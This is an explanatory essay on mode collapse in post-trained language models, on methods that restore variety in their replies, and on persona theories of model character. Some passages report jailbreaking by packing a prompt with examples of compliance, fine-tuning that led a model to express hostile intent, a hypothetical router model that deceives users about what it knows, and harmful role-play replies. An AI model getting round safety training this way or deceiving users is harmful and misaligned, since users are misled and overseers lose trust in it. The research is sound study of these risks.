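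Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, but their equation doesn't support a claim that strong. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities don't change. In the example, the probabilities of the right answers drift apart only because a wrong answer keeps the average reward below 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes the same effect in GRPO, which has the model write a group of replies to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. When all the replies in a group are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt. The equation also leaves out the KL penalty. With that penalty, the optimal model in the example keeps the right answers at odds of 5 to 3, so training that reaches the optimum has to restore those odds if they have drifted.

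Their experiments do show severe collapse in practice. In a grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 routes led to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end it almost always went to the one with more routes, even with an entropy bonus. As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its answer appears in the group, which cancels the advantage of being common. In another test, Gemma 3 4B had to propose different hypotheses that all fitted the same data. The table shows the percentage of valid hypotheses that each trained model found.

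| Task | GRPO | GRPO with rewards divided by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Logical expressions | 9.5 | 60.7 |

The comparison does not include the untuned model, so we can't tell how much of the narrowness came from GRPO and how much was already in Gemma. But it does show that changing only the reward can greatly affect variety. In theory, this rule makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so equally good answers become equally common, however rare they were before. That suits a search for hypotheses better than a conversation, where an unusual but acceptable phrasing needn't appear as often as an ordinary one.

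### What imperfect training adds

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows the gap between the optimum and real training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. The optimum keeps the two numbers in the base model's proportions. However, across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most produced 1, which was also the more likely number under the base model. The optimum would not make 2 more likely than 1, so the training process itself must have led the other collapsed runs to produce 2.

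Huang and colleagues consider an ideal training step, which maximises reward while staying close to the current model. They prove that it multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded replies by the same factor. If two right answers start at 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong one at 0.2, such steps would remove the wrong answer and leave the right ones at 0.625 and 0.375, still in a ratio of 5 to 3. Sinha and colleagues' equation assumes the same reward but gives a different result because it follows ordinary gradient steps, which change the scores of common answers more.

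Real training also relies on a limited number of samples, and the resulting noise reduces variety even when it favours no answer. For example, a model might start by giving two answers equally often. In each round, someone draws ten replies and resets the model's probabilities to the shares among those ten. If the draw splits six to four, the next round starts from 60% and 40%. An answer that drops to zero can't return. Each answer's share still averages 50% over many runs, but the chance that two replies from the same model differ falls by a tenth per round on average, from 50% to 17% after ten rounds. Real training changes the model much less at each step but takes many more steps.

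Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples, which amounts to giving every reply a reward of 1 without subtracting the average. Under a condition on the shape of the entropy, the expected entropy falls at each step even though the average change to the network is zero. When they instead gave every reply a reward of −1, entropy still fell over the long run, as the theory predicts, even though this penalises common replies most often and might be expected to increase variety. This suggests that extra reinforcement of common replies is not the whole explanation.

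The theory also implies that less noisy training should preserve more variety. Subtracting a baseline, such as the group's average reward, reduces the noise. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the methods that subtracted a baseline lost less entropy while reaching a similar reward.

However, part of any fall in entropy may come from removing mistakes, as it did with embedding distance. Write ρ for the share of correct replies, H₊ for the entropy among correct replies and H₋ for the entropy among wrong ones. The total is

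H = h(ρ) + ρH₊ + (1 − ρ)H₋

where h(ρ) is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 0.69. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, H₋ was usually several times H₊. Suppose that H₊ is 20 and H₋ is 60. If accuracy rises from 30% to 80% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from 48.6 to 28.5, although the model has lost none of its variety among correct answers.

Training also removes some correct answers. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics for 20 passes through the data, then allowed it many attempts at each test problem. Without a KL penalty, the model did best on problems like those it had trained on, but its performance collapsed on Apex2025, a much harder set. If training had removed only wrong answers, this model should have done at least as well over many attempts as the models trained with a penalty. A penalty helped preserve the variety of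 correct answers, but a strong one also limited the gain in accuracy.

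## When is variety wanted, and what brings it back?

Varied replies can be worse than identical ones. In a comment under *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Paul Christiano gave the example of a user asking whether a statement is true when the model assigns it a probability of 80%. He wrote that the intended behaviour is to say "Probably" every time, rather than "Yes" in 80% of replies and "No" in the rest.

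As in the number question, sampling reduces accuracy. If the 80% estimate is accurate, sampled answers are right 68% of the time, while always answering "Yes" is right 80% of the time. Answering "Probably" also lets each user see how much to trust the answer. A user who gets a sampled "No" can't know that four out of five other users got a "Yes".

Christiano doubted that text-davinci-002 was good enough to do this. He expected it to say "Yes" every time, so its replies would no longer show any uncertainty. With a well-calibrated base model, a user could still recover the 80% by counting how often it replied "Yes".

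Varied replies are useful when someone will use more than one, or when predictability is a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors. A writer choosing among ten story ideas gains nothing from ten copies of the best one, and simulated survey respondents have to differ in the ways real ones do.

Variety also matters when a model makes repeated attempts at a hard problem. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving any given problem, and each attempt is independent. In twenty attempts per problem, it will solve 88% of the problems. If the model instead settles on one approach per problem, and that approach works for 10% of problems, it will solve only 10% in twenty attempts. Both models would get the same score on a test that allows one attempt.

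RLHF can't distinguish these cases because it scores each reply separately, so a joke gets the same reward the hundredth time it is told as the first. Christiano pointed out that the reward depends only on the prompt and the reply, whereas people's preferences also depend on what other copies of the model are producing.

### Asking for several answers at once

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, call their version verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of just one joke. The user or a program then picks from the list.

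Their explanation is that a tuned model still gives its most likely reply, but that reply depends on the request. If the request is "tell me a joke", the most likely reply is one stock joke. If the request is for five jokes, the reply has to contain five, and if it is for a list of jokes with probabilities, the reply has to look like a description of the jokes that exist.

Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each. They collected 30 replies per prompt, five at a time, and measured the average embedding distance between them. It gave 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly. They also asked people to rate pairs of replies from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and included a plain list request without probabilities.

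| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The plain list accounts for nearly all of the gain on jokes but almost none of it on stories, where asking for probabilities seems to matter.

The extra variety can also help in training. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% after fine-tuning on questions requested one at a time, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

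Simulated people also became more realistic. In 200 conversations, a model played someone being asked to donate to the charity Save the Children. With verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 matched the human spread of donations about as well as a Llama model fine-tuned on real donors' replies. Its language was still more complex than people's.

With this method, the model has to write five replies to supply one, and quality falls when the list gets too long. Even with five replies, the basic version lowered the quality of the writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the drop was smaller in larger models. Versions that let the model reason first, or ask for more replies over several turns, avoided the drop in the larger models. On 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, the replies covered more of the correct answers, and nearly all the replies were still right.

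### Do the stated probabilities mean anything?

The best evidence that they do comes from the question about US states. Zhang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet stated in ten trials and compared them with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The KL divergence was 0.12, which by Pinsker's inequality means that the two distributions differ in where they put at most about a quarter of the probability. Direct requests for a state mostly returned California and Texas.

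This is one question, and a single trial may be less accurate than the average of ten. In the wider test on 40 questions, Zhang and colleagues counted the answers and ignored the stated probabilities.

For a story, the number can't be the literal probability of that text. A story labelled 0.12 is at best an example of a kind of story that makes up 12% of the total, and none of these tests checks whether it is.

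Two other results suggest that the exact numbers matter little for variety. Asking for a "percentage" or a "confidence" instead of a "probability" also produced more varied poems. In the donation experiment, one of the two best-performing set-ups let the model decide how many replies to list, then chose among them at random without using the stated probabilities.

The stated probabilities do give users rough control over variety. When the prompt asks only for replies with a probability below some threshold, lowering the threshold increases variety. The probabilities matter more in a simulated survey, where a program can draw answers in the stated proportions. Tuned models can often describe a distribution they can't sample from, so the program does the sampling, and the accuracy of the result depends on the model's description.

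### Randomness from outside the model

A program can also put the randomness into the prompt. For the number question, it could draw a whole number from 1 to 100 and tell the model to answer 10 if the draw is 45 or less, 90 if it is between 46 and 85, and 50 otherwise. Even a model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would produce the right proportions, because the prompt varies. But this requires knowing the answers and their shares in advance. For a story, the program might supply a random word instead, which changes the story without aiming at any particular distribution.

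String Seed of Thought, a method by Misaki and Akiba, puts a random string into the model's reasoning as a source of randomness. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compared it with the untrained Qwen3-8B, which was also allowed to reason. With the method, the average distance between replies to open-ended requests rose only from 0.136 to 0.178, while accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 79.7% to 61.9%. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 16 different shades with the method and 18 without it.

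These results are poor, but they come from one small model, and the paper that reports them proposes a rival method. A random string helps only if the model uses it to make a choice, and a larger model might do that better.

### Changing which replies training rewards

Developers can also change the training. GX-Chen and colleagues, who showed that the usual optimum can be very narrow, propose a correction to the reward called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). The developer first sets a threshold for a good reply. Among the good replies in a group, the one with the highest reference probability becomes the anchor, a. Every other good reply y then gets the reward

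R′(y) = R(a) + β log[ref(a) / ref(y)]

The less probable a good reply was before training, the larger its bonus. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

G(y) ∝ ref(y) exp(R′(y)/β) = ref(a) exp(R(a)/β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so all good replies become equally likely. In the earlier example with replies A, B and C, ordinary training at β = 0.1 gave B 76% of the probability. If all three count as good, MARA changes their rewards from 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 to 1.00, 1.05 and 1.09, which gives each reply a third of the probability.

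B was the best reply, but that no longer counts in its favor. If the developer raises the threshold to 1.1, only B passes, and it keeps its 76%. By setting the threshold, the developer chooses how much quality to give up for variety.

The reward model also has to be hard to fool, especially with long replies. Suppose two replies of 200 tokens both pass, and one has a log-probability lower by 0.5 per token. At β = 0.1, the less probable reply's bonus is larger by 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10, far more than the differences in quality in the example. Training would therefore strongly favour any odd text that the reward model wrongly passes.

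Equal probability for every good text also doesn't mean equal probability for every idea. If one view has a hundred acceptable wordings and another has one, the first gets 99% of the replies. Still, GX-Chen and colleagues report that the correction improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that design molecules, without a separate measure of diversity.

Preference tuning with pairs of replies allows a similar change. In ordinary DPO on a model's own output, the preferred reply is usually the one with the highest reward and the rejected one has the lowest. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose the pairs differently. For each prompt they

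1. sample a pool of replies from the model and score them with a reward model;
2. set aside a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group;
3. take the most unusual reply in the high group as the preferred one;
4. take the most typical reply in the low group as the rejected one.

The rest of the training is ordinary DPO. "Unusual" can mean that the model gave the reply a low probability, that it contains rare words, or that another language model picked it out. A setting controls the size of the two groups. At 0% they contain only the best and worst replies, which is ordinary DPO, and at 50% together they include every reply.

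Lanchantin and colleagues tried this on requests for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct called the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Across 10,000 replies, their method produced up to 45.6% more variety in these attributes than DPO applied in the same way, and the replies were at least as good. They report a 74.6% increase in variety for stories.

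In the persona task, every reply in the right format earned the same reward, so the model lost no reward by giving rarer replies. All the training also used a single prompt. *Forty Shades of Blue* tests the method more broadly. On open-ended requests, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average distance from 0.132 to 0.274 when the model answered directly, but only from 0.136 to 0.200 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, average accuracy on seven general tests also fell by about four points.

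### Putting the variety in a label

The last two methods change the model's default behavior, which is a drawback when a user wants one reliable answer. Two newer methods make the variety depend on a label, a short piece of text that comes before the reply.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, start during pretraining. Another language model reads each passage of the training text and writes tags for it, such as its topic, location and the people it mentions. The new model learns to write the tags first and then the passage. During SFT, the example replies have tags too, but the loss leaves them out, so the training hardly changes which tags the model picks. The model's output then has two parts:

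P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(tags | prompt) × P(reply | prompt, tags)

SFT teaches a model how to write a good reply on a given subject, but the choice of subject stays close to what pretraining taught. When asked for a story that begins "Once upon a time", one model first wrote tags for Baghdad and a man named Mir Hussein, then wrote a story around them and showed the user only the story.

Springer and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes this way. They had a language model describe each story's setting, genre, main character and so on in one word each, then calculated the entropy of those words.

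| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After SFT with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| The same, but without writing tags first | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

For the largest model, the tags closed about 85% of the gap between SFT and the base model, compared with 73% for the smallest and 56% for the middle one. The last row shows that the variety depends on the tags, since a model that skips them is about as repetitive as one trained with ordinary SFT. Accuracy on general tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary SFT.

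In a second experiment, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that differed in how many topics they covered. After ordinary SFT, the variety of topics in a model's own stories rose and fell with the variety in its training set. When the models were trained with tags, the variety in their stories depended much less on the training set.

The main drawback is that the developer has to pretrain the model again. Adding tags only during SFT gave the 1-billion-parameter model a score of 7.06, less than halfway from ordinary SFT to the full method. Writing the tags took about three days on a machine with eight H100 chips, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model. Larger models can reuse the same tags, though. The experiments also stop at SFT, so they don't show whether the variety would survive preference tuning.

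*Forty Shades of Blue* uses simpler labels that don't require new pretraining. In its method, MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), the system prompt assigns the model one of six roles with a label such as "You are role 1", but doesn't describe how that role should behave. During reinforcement learning, each role answers the same prompt. A reply earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five replies, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on the original model's replies to that prompt. After training, a user can get varied answers by prompting several roles, or a single answer by leaving the label out.

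The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. Distance is the average over replies to open-ended requests, and accuracy is the average over seven general tests.

| Version | Distance, answering directly | Accuracy | Distance, reasoning first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.132 | 62.9% | 0.136 | 75.8% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 0.274 | 66.2% | 0.200 | 71.7% |
| MoDA | 0.482 | 73.2% | 0.909 | 76.8% |

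The accuracy figures come from the trained model without a role label, so they show that ordinary use didn't suffer, but they don't measure the quality of the varied replies. A distance of 0.909 also looks suspiciously high, because replies to entirely different prompts had a distance of 0.8 to 0.9 in Jiang and colleagues' data. The embedding models differ, but replies to one prompt ought to have more in common than that. On a separate set of creative prompts, the benchmark scored the varied replies themselves. Their quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 for the version that reasons and rose from 4.58 to 5.47 for the version that answers directly.

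A printed example shows the same problem on a small scale. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six, while the six roles named six different books. Four of those were *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*, which are strange choices for a list of top books and suggest that the roles introduced a new repetitive pattern.

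When the reward dropped the quality threshold and counted only distance, the replies were the most varied, but accuracy under the role labels collapsed. Using the labels without training wasn't enough, since MoDA's distance was 77% higher than with labels alone.

### Can a prompt recover what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues concluded that the narrowing lies in the network's weights, which suggests that changing the prompt or the decoding can't undo it. Zhang and colleagues write that aligned models keep much of their variety and that prompting can bring it out. But Karouzos and colleagues only took away the model's reasoning and didn't ask it for a list, as Zhang and colleagues did.

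Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tülu 3 70B and its base model. The average distance between the base model's poems was 45.4%. After DPO, poems requested directly had an average distance of 10.8%, or 24% of the base model's. Verbalized sampling raised the distance to about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's.

So a third of the variety was still missing in the most favourable test. Springer and colleagues got a similar result with stories from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Asking the tuned models to brainstorm ideas first raised variety, and asking them for up to 32 different stories in one conversation raised it more, but neither method matched the base models. The researchers didn't test stated probabilities, and they measured the entropy of descriptive words instead of embedding distance, so the sizes of the two gaps aren't comparable.

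A prompt can reverse part of the narrowing even if the narrowing is in the weights, because the weights give a different distribution for every prompt. Post-training mostly involves ordinary requests, and it can narrow the replies to those far more than the replies to a request for a list. *Mysteries of mode collapse* noted in 2022 that text-davinci-002 gave varied random numbers when the prompt imitated a session in the programming language Python, and that it described the shapes of letters better after a few examples that each used a different approach.

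A larger model may be able to write a wider range of stories but also stick more closely to one of them unless the prompt asks for others. Springer and colleagues found that larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from verbalized sampling as their smaller versions did, though two pairs of models are too few to be sure of the pattern.

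It is also easier to restore the amount of variety than the original proportions. The poem comparison shows only that the tuned model's poems differ more from one another than before, not that they are the ones the base model would have written. Zhang and colleagues did compare proportions for the US states, and the answers came closer to the proportions in the pretraining text. But any large model can list the states, while nobody can list all the tones an assistant might take or the views it might express.

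Most people ask an assistant a plain question and read one reply. They won't ask for five answers with probabilities, and may not know that the model could give others, so better prompts don't help them. They would get more varied answers only if developers changed the model's training or the system around it.

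## If replies are samples, what is a model's character?

A single reply to a question is one sample from many possible replies. A screenshot of a rude reply shows that the assistant can be rude after that prompt, but it doesn't show whether this happens once in ten replies or once in a million.

A trait is therefore a property of a distribution. For any behaviour that a reader can recognise in a reply, such as rudeness, flattery or refusal, the overall rate is

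rate = Σ P(situation) × P(behaviour | situation)

The sum runs over the situations where people use the assistant, weighted by how often each comes up. An assistant's character consists of many such rates and how they change across situations.

An average score can hide large differences in character. Suppose readers score the bluntness of replies from 0 to 10. One assistant always scores 5. A second scores 0 or 10 at random, with equal probability, and a third scores 0 with beginners and 10 with experts. If half the users are experts, all three average 5. The spread of the scores distinguishes the first assistant from the other two, but telling the second from the third requires knowing which users were experts.

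### Looking for rare behaviour

Suppose an assistant threatens the user in 1 of every 1,000 replies, and the replies are independent. The chance of seeing at least one threat in n replies is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Replies read | Chance of seeing a threat |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Suppose each reply from an assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a threat. If the assistant writes a million replies a day, it will make about a thousand threats a day, yet a tester who reads 1,000 replies will see none more than a third of the time. After 1,000 replies without a threat, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3 in 1,000.

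A test that uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, may never find the threat. Suppose the threat depends on a single word with a probability of 0.1%, and the harmless alternative has a probability of 99.9%. Greedy decoding picks the harmless word every time, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 produces the threat only about once in a million replies. Greedy decoding can also exaggerate a trait. If an assistant agrees with a false claim 51% of the time, the test records agreement every time. Testers therefore need to use the same sampling settings that users get.

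They also need varied prompts. Suppose the assistant threatens everyone who sends a certain kind of message, which makes up 1 in 1,000 messages, and nobody else. The overall rate is the same as before. A tester who reads one reply to each of 1,000 random prompts still has a 63% chance of finding the problem. With ten replies to each of 100 prompts, the chance drops to 9.5%, because ten replies to a harmless prompt reveal no more than one. Spreading the replies over many prompts is therefore better for finding a problem, while repeating one prompt is better for measuring how often a known problem occurs. As with the number question, each reply should come from a new conversation.

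Even small changes in wording can matter. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of a person and a choice between two answers, A and B. They changed one attribute of the person at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured the change in log P(A) − log P(B). They tested 57 attributes on seven pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a base version and a trained version.

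Zhou and colleagues used one set of prompts to estimate how much training had strengthened or weakened the effect of each attribute. When they reworded the prompts, this pattern predicted the effects less well than a newly estimated one in all six pairs they tested. When they changed only the worked examples in the prompt, the old pattern often remained useful. A trait's strength may therefore depend on the prompt's wording, so anyone who reports a rate should state the prompts, number of replies and settings used to measure it.

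### One model, many characters

A base model can continue many kinds of text, from a sermon to a ransom note. In 2022 janus, who also popularised the term "mode collapse", argued that such a model is best seen as a simulator. On this view, the model is like a law of physics, and the characters in its text are like the things that obey the law. The same model can write a hero and a villain with opposing goals, so janus's view attributes those goals to the characters rather than the model. Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that role-play and simulation are useful ways to understand language models, as Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) note in *The Assistant Axis*.

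In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea into an account of what post-training does. They don't claim that the core idea is original. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, which they call personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

The formal version of *The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters who would probably give the trained reply gain weight, and the others lose it:

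new weight ∝ old weight × P(trained reply | prompt, character)

Training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, so which version a user gets depends partly on chance and on the conversation so far. This explains why filling the prompt with examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests is a known way to get round a model's safety training. Each example makes a version that complies with everything more likely.

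### Does the evidence support persona selection?

Much of the evidence comes from training that had unexpected side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it also began to express a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were still the nineteenth century and put the number of US states at 38. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would write the trained replies.

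Suppose, for example, that the Assistant is well-meaning with a weight of 98% and malicious with a weight of 2%. The well-meaning version adds an unrequested security hole 1% of the time, and the malicious one does so half the time. One training example with such a hole raises the malicious version's weight to 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the prompt had asked for insecure code, both versions would have complied equally often and the weights would not have moved. In experiments, asking for insecure code in the training prompts did prevent the wider change in behaviour.

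One commenter under *The persona selection model* objected that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Plenty of well-meaning programmers write insecure code through ignorance. Suppose the weights are 79% on a careful programmer, 20% on a careless one and 1% on a malicious one, and the careless and malicious programmers add security holes equally often. The first example raises the weight on malice to about 4%, and further examples can never raise it above 5%, because the careless programmer stays 20 times as likely as the malicious one. With these numbers, the account predicts a sloppy assistant rather than a hostile one.

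A defender of the post answered that the training examples did not look like ordinary mistakes, since many inserted a vulnerability for no apparent reason. The critic disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away, so I find the bird result more convincing. The critic's main request still applies, though. If a theory's starting weights can be chosen after the results are known, the theory should also make surprising predictions beforehand.

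Measurements inside models are less open to this objection. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o that found an internal pattern whose strength controlled the hostile behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a kind of character the model could already write. But some internal patterns appear only after post-training, and Marks and colleagues warn that those inherited from pretraining may just be easier to interpret.

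### Is there anything behind the character?

If a model only plays the Assistant, something else might be choosing which character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. In the "operating system" view, the model has no goals and merely runs the character. The "router" view falls between these two, with training able to create a simple mechanism that switches between characters.

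A router could deceive users even if no character lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might normally write as Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, but switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial is sincere, so testing each character's honesty would not reveal a problem, but the user still gets a false impression of what the system can answer.

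One experiment counts against the purest form of the operating system view. The researchers wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for help with a probability problem if it lands heads or with poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, the tuned model favoured the outcome that led to the task it prefers as the Assistant, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues think this could mean that the model itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over to its other characters.

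Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences that stay the same whichever character the model plays. They had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks as the Assistant and found a direction in its internal state that predicted the choices. When they told the model to be evil, its preferences had a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the direction learned from the Assistant still predicted them, with a correlation of 0.24. Pushing the internal state along this direction also changed the choices of all six other characters they tested. Different characters therefore seem to share some of the machinery that produces preferences, even when their preferences differ. The researchers found no clear sign of a common set of preferences underneath the characters, which is mild evidence against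 the shoggoth view.

All this may change as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. A participant in the same online discussion expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant until it matches no character in the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues report that the account lost no predictive power during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression they did not measure. They also think the account could become much less useful.

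### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tried to locate the Assistant among the other characters a model can play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and worked with activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes as it processes text. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions with five different instructions per role, which gave 1,200 replies for each.
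2. Another language model removed the replies that didn't take on the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies, to get one list of numbers per role.
4. They computed the direction along which these averages differed most.

In all three models, roles such as reviewer and consultant lay towards one end of this direction, while bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters lay towards the opposite end. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the Assistant's average activations minus the average over the fully played roles. Both averages are means of internal states, not of texts.

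To test the axis, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made models more likely to treat an assigned role as their own identity. Asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally replied that it was Qwen, but after the push it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years' experience. A stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the Assistant made models harder to misuse. Prompts that assign the model a villainous role had drawn harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time. The push reduced this rate significantly, mostly because the models redirected the answer towards something harmless.

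The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers added it to two base models, the models wrote about more helpers, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the claim that post-training builds the Assistant out of existing human types.

Models also moved along the axis during ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the conversation was about coding or writing, and drifted away from it in emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change since the previous reply. The farther a model was from the Assistant, the more harmful its replies to a later request tended to be, though the correlation was moderate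 (0.39 to 0.52). Distance also doesn't separate harmful characters from harmless ones, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon does more harm.

As a remedy, they stopped the activations from drifting too far. Write h for the activations, v for the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ for the lowest allowed position along it. The rule is

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

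If τ is 10, the rule adds 4 units of v when the current position is 6 and changes nothing when the position is above 10. With τ set near the Assistant's usual position, the rule reduced harmful replies to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

One of their case studies shows why a single transcript is weak evidence. Qwen first played a broker of illegal financial information and consistently answered unethical questions. After several innocent requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's usual range. It then refused a request about fake passports in half of the reruns. Someone publishing a single transcript could therefore have shown either a responsible assistant or a criminal one, from the same model and the same user messages.

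Lu and colleagues state several limitations of their study. None of the three models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning. Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, and the list of roles is probably incomplete. A straight line may also be too simple to describe the Assistant, and some of the Assistant's traits may be stored in the network's weights without showing up in the activations.

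### What each lever changes

A developer who wants a blunter assistant can change the prompt, the temperature, the training or the activations. Each acts at a different point.

| Lever | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the text on which every probability depends | the network and the decoding rule |
| Temperature | how evenly the system draws among tokens | which token is most probable |
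| Fine-tuning | the network, and so the distribution after any prompt | the decoding rule |
| Adding a vector to the activations | the internal state while the model runs | the trained weights and the prompt |

Suppose the assistant gives a blunt reply 20% of the time, and the choice depends on one token. A temperature of 2 raises the share to 33%, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to 6%. No temperature can raise it above 50%, because temperature doesn't change which option is more likely. An instruction to be blunt can raise it above 50%, but only in conversations that include the instruction.

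Fine-tuning on blunt replies can raise the share of blunt replies in every context. If Marks and colleagues are right, it also makes other traits common among blunt people more likely, perhaps impatience or sarcasm. It can also change how the model responds to requests for other outlooks. Adding a vector has side effects too, such as the mystical prose, and requires access to the model's internals.

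These ways of shaping character can act on the same patterns inside the network. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports patterns of activity that control character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, the patterns for traits such as flattery respond to instructions, examples in the prompt and training data. A developer could therefore track one internal measurement to see whether a new prompt or training set has made the model more prone to flattery.

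### The average of two characters

Activations are numbers, so two characters do have an average. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, show what it sounds like. They represented each of about 2,000 characters by its average activations over 40 questions, minus those of the model with no character. A straight-line blend of characters x₁ and x₂ is

v(t) = (1 − t)x₁ + t x₂

so t = 0 gives the first character, t = 1 the second and t = 0.5 their mean. In one example, x₁ is a gentle paediatrician who avoids conflict and x₂ a combative trial lawyer. A colleague has criticised their work in front of the team. The paediatrician thanks the colleague and suggests talking after the meeting. The lawyer rebuts the criticism on the spot. The halfway blend announces that it would both appreciate and challenge the criticism, calls feedback valuable and then strongly disagrees. At t = 0.7 the reply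 swings back and forth between defending the work and making peace.

A character midway between two others need not be muddled like this. Xu and colleagues also went from one character to the other by a curved path that passes close to characters the model can already play. Halfway along it, the reply calmly accepts the valid points and asks for a follow-up meeting to present evidence, as a believable person somewhere between the two might. The straight line fails because it cuts through a region where no real character lies, just as the horseshoe's centre of gravity lies outside the metal.

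To measure this, they computed the average similarity of the replies from 20 turns of dialogue at each point. The table covers the 50 pairs of characters for which the two paths differed most.

| Path | First character | Halfway | Second character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Curved path | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

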